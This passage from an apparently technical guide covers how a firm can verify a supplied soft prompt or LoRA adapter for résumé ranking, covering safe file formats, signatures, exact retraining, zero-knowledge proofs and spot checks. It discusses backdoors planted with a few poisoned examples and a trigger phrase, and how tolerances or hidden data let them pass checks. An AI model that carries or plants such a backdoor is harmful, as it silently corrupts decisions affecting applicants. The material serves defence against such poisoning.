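For the 20-vector prompt, the header would list one block of 16-bit numbers with the shape 20 × 4,096, running from byte 0 to byte 163,840. A program only has to copy these numbers into memory. PyTorch's *Safetensors* notes that the header can't exceed 100 megabytes, which stops a malformed one from filling the memory. The first vLLM flaw involved compact files that list only some of the numbers along with their positions, and the format has no equivalent of these.

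In 2023, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI had a security company, Trail of Bits, examine the safetensors library. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the results allowed all three organisations to move towards using it by default. However, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that the tool for converting PyTorch files could run malicious code. Any converter has to open the unsafe file first, so a deployer should ask the supplier for a safetensors file or do the conversion on an isolated machine.

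The other finding is that the library didn't check for exceptional values, which usually means infinities and results that aren't valid numbers. One such value in a soft prompt could spread through the model's layers and ruin every answer. A deployer can check for such values in a few lines of code, and also confirm that the file contains a single block of the expected shape and type.

vLLM's documentation describes prompt embeddings as PyTorch tensors, so a deployer who receives a safetensors file has to convert the numbers anyway. The safest way is to copy the checked numbers into a new file and send only that to the server. The supplier then controls 81,920 ordinary numbers and nothing else. Those numbers can still contain the "hobbies" backdoor, which no file format can exclude.

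### What a signature proves

A safe format doesn't stop someone from swapping the file on its way to the deployer, but a cryptographic signature makes a swap easy to detect. It works as follows:

1. The supplier computes a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.
2. The supplier lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with a private key.
3. The deployer checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.

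*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signed manifest for all of a model's files. This matters for LoRA adapters because they come with a configuration file, and someone who altered only that file could change how strongly the adapter affects the model. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced an open-source library that can sign models of any format and size.

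A valid signature on the résumé ranker would show that it was signed by someone holding the supplier's key and hadn't been changed since. The signature would still be valid if the supplier had planted a backdoor before signing. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

A supplier can also sign claims about a file, such as how they trained it or what it scored on a test. The signature proves who made the claim but not that it is true. Under CoSAI's approach, the deployer first decides whether to trust the supplier, then withdraws that trust if a claim turns out to be false. This gives a supplier with a reputation a reason to be honest, but it has little effect on one who can sell the next prompt under a new name.

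An independent auditor's signature can be more useful, because it ties the audit to one exact file. Without it, a supplier could submit a clean soft prompt for audit and then deliver a different one. The firm can do the same for its own tests by recording the hash of the file it tested and setting the server to reject any file with a different hash.

### What the guidance asks of deployers

CoSAI's guidance is advice from industry and not law. It asks anyone who uses a supplied model to do four things:

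- Decide in advance whose signatures to accept, along with any other conditions, such as a ban on pickle files.
- Check who signed the file, then check that the file is intact. The best times are straight after downloading it and again just before loading it.
- Compare any signed claims with the same conditions.
- Sign any new model made from the file, and pass on the information already verified.

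If a firm merges a supplier's LoRA adapter into its base model, the merged model has a new hash, so the supplier's signature no longer covers it. The firm should sign the merged model itself and record which adapter and base model it used.

CoSAI also says the deployer remains responsible for whether the whole system meets the required standards. A firm that checks every signature still has to test how its ranker treats applicants.

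### Retraining the prompt to check its origin

The firm could get much stronger evidence if the supplier released the training data, the code and the random seed. It could require this by contract, just as it could require a legible prompt. The firm could then repeat the training and compare the result with the supplier's file. If every number matched, the file would almost certainly have come from that data and code.

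Honest retraining often gives slightly different numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different processors add numbers in different orders, and these small differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

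*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that training can be repeatable on one platform with one software version, but an exact match isn't generally guaranteed on other hardware or versions. So the firm's simplest option is to rent the type of processor the supplier used and install the same software version.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPEN-1B* that checks that accept a close match instead of an exact one could miss a backdoor, because a few training examples are enough to plant one. Lelle's adapters needed only 25 examples.

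Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can reproduce any training step exactly, on several kinds of processor. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order and computes each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. It also presents the training data in the same order regardless of how many machines take part. Repeating the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so they plan for many volunteers to check different steps. A soft prompt takes far less training, so one auditor could repeat its whole training run.

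The software builds on RepOps, a library of reproducible operations that *Verde* (2025) describes. Computing sums in a fixed order slows training. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites one such system in which matrix multiplication is about 20% slower. It also reports that the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end, so the slowdown is evidently acceptable even for very large models.

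*Hawkeye* (2026) avoids the slowdown by imitating the supplier's hardware. An auditor who knows which graphics processor the supplier used can reproduce its matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. This worked in every test on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, but training also involves other operations.

An exact match shows where the file came from. The data may still be poisoned or unfair, but the firm can now read it. If the trigger is "competitive falconry", the phrase or something close to it probably appears in the training examples, next to rankings that make no sense. Searching for that kind of pattern is much easier than searching through 81,920 numbers.

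A firm that has retrained the prompt doesn't need the supplier's file. It can use its own copy, and can leave out any suspicious examples and choose its own seed and starting words. An exact match is more useful when one auditor checks a file for many deployers who can't all repeat the training.

### Proving how a supplier trained a file

A supplier that won't release its data can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a calculation was correct without revealing the numbers in it. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such proofs for LoRA training on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. The proofs cover the model's predictions, the calculation of how each adapter weight should change, and the change itself.

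The deployer can check the proof for one training step in under four seconds, but the supplier needs much longer to produce it. For the smallest model, proving a step with one training example took 122 seconds, and making the cryptographic commitments that fix the hidden numbers in advance took another 156 seconds. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take more than three days. The 30,000 steps that Lester and colleagues used for prompt tuning would take about 97 days, even with one example per step.

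The bigger problem for an audit is that the proof hides the training data. If the supplier added 25 poisoned examples and then followed the stated procedure, the proof would be valid even though the adapter had a backdoor.

This problem doesn't arise if the firm provides the data and pays a contractor to do the training. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, designed spot checks for this situation. The contractor divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few steps, and sends the firm hashes of the values at the edges of every block. After training, the firm picks some blocks at random. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't tamper with, repeats the calculations in those blocks and compares the results.

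If the contractor tampered with k blocks and the firm checks a share π of all blocks, then

chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − π)^k.

Suppose there are 1,000 blocks and the contractor tampered with 100 of them. Checking ten at random gives about a 65% chance of catching the tampering. If the contractor tampered with one block, the chance is 1%. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend targeted checks. To catch poisoned data, the firm can check the first block of layers at every step, because that is where the data enters the model.

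The spot checks allow for small rounding differences, and *Hawkeye* warns that a dishonest contractor might exploit such an allowance. Jin and colleagues found this problem when they used their method to check a trained model's answers. A common 16-bit number format required an allowance large enough for an attacker to exploit, while the rounding differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller with 32-bit numbers.

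Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model. Their method proves only how the finished model scores on text that an auditor chooses. The supplier must commit to the weights before seeing the text, so they can't adjust the model to suit it. The score can be a measure of fairness, such as the difference in the model's errors between two groups.

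A deployer who has the soft prompt can run such a test without any proof, so the method is more useful when the supplier keeps the prompt on its own server. Like any other test, it would miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the auditor's text.

| Method | Who sees the training data | What it establishes | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | The deployer or an auditor | The file came from the released data and code | One more training run |
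| Spot checks (Jin and colleagues) | The deployer, who provides it, and the contractor | The checked blocks followed the agreed training | 11–36% more training time on two language models, and 131–304 GB of storage per 2,048 examples |
| Proof of every step (Liao and colleagues) | Only the supplier | The training followed the stated procedure | 278–803 seconds per step with one example |
| Proof of a score (Liang and colleagues) | Only the supplier | The finished model's score on chosen text | 41–131 seconds for the main operations |

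Nobody seems to have built a proof of training for soft prompts. It would probably take nearly as much computation as one for LoRA. A soft prompt has fewer numbers to update, but the proof would still have to cover the base model's calculations at every step.

### Replacing the soft prompt

If the evidence is too weak, the firm can do without the supplier's file. The simplest replacement is a written instruction, which the firm can read in full. It may perform much worse, since written instructions in Kongsomjit and colleagues' tests scored only about a third as high as soft prompts. But a written instruction isn't tied to one base model, so the firm could use it with a newer, stronger model, which might make up the difference.

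The firm can also train its own soft prompt, which takes little computing time. Kongsomjit and colleagues trained each of theirs in less than a minute on one GPU, although their tasks were small. Getting enough résumés with reliable rankings is harder. Nobody seems to have measured how much performance deployers typically lose by training their own prompt. A firm with data as good as the supplier's might lose nothing, while one with only a few dozen examples could lose a lot.

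The firm can measure the loss by running every option on the same test cases. Suppose it has 1,000 pairs of résumés and knows which applicant in each pair is better qualified. The supplier's prompt gets 910 right and the firm's own prompt gets 900. Suppose also that on 60 pairs exactly one prompt is right, the supplier's on 35 and the firm's on 25. Two equally good prompts would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time, so the firm has little reason from this test to prefer the supplier's file.

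Replacing the file removes any backdoor the supplier planted in it, but not one in the base model. The replacement can also be unfair, especially if the firm trained it on its own past hiring decisions, so it needs the same matched-pair tests.
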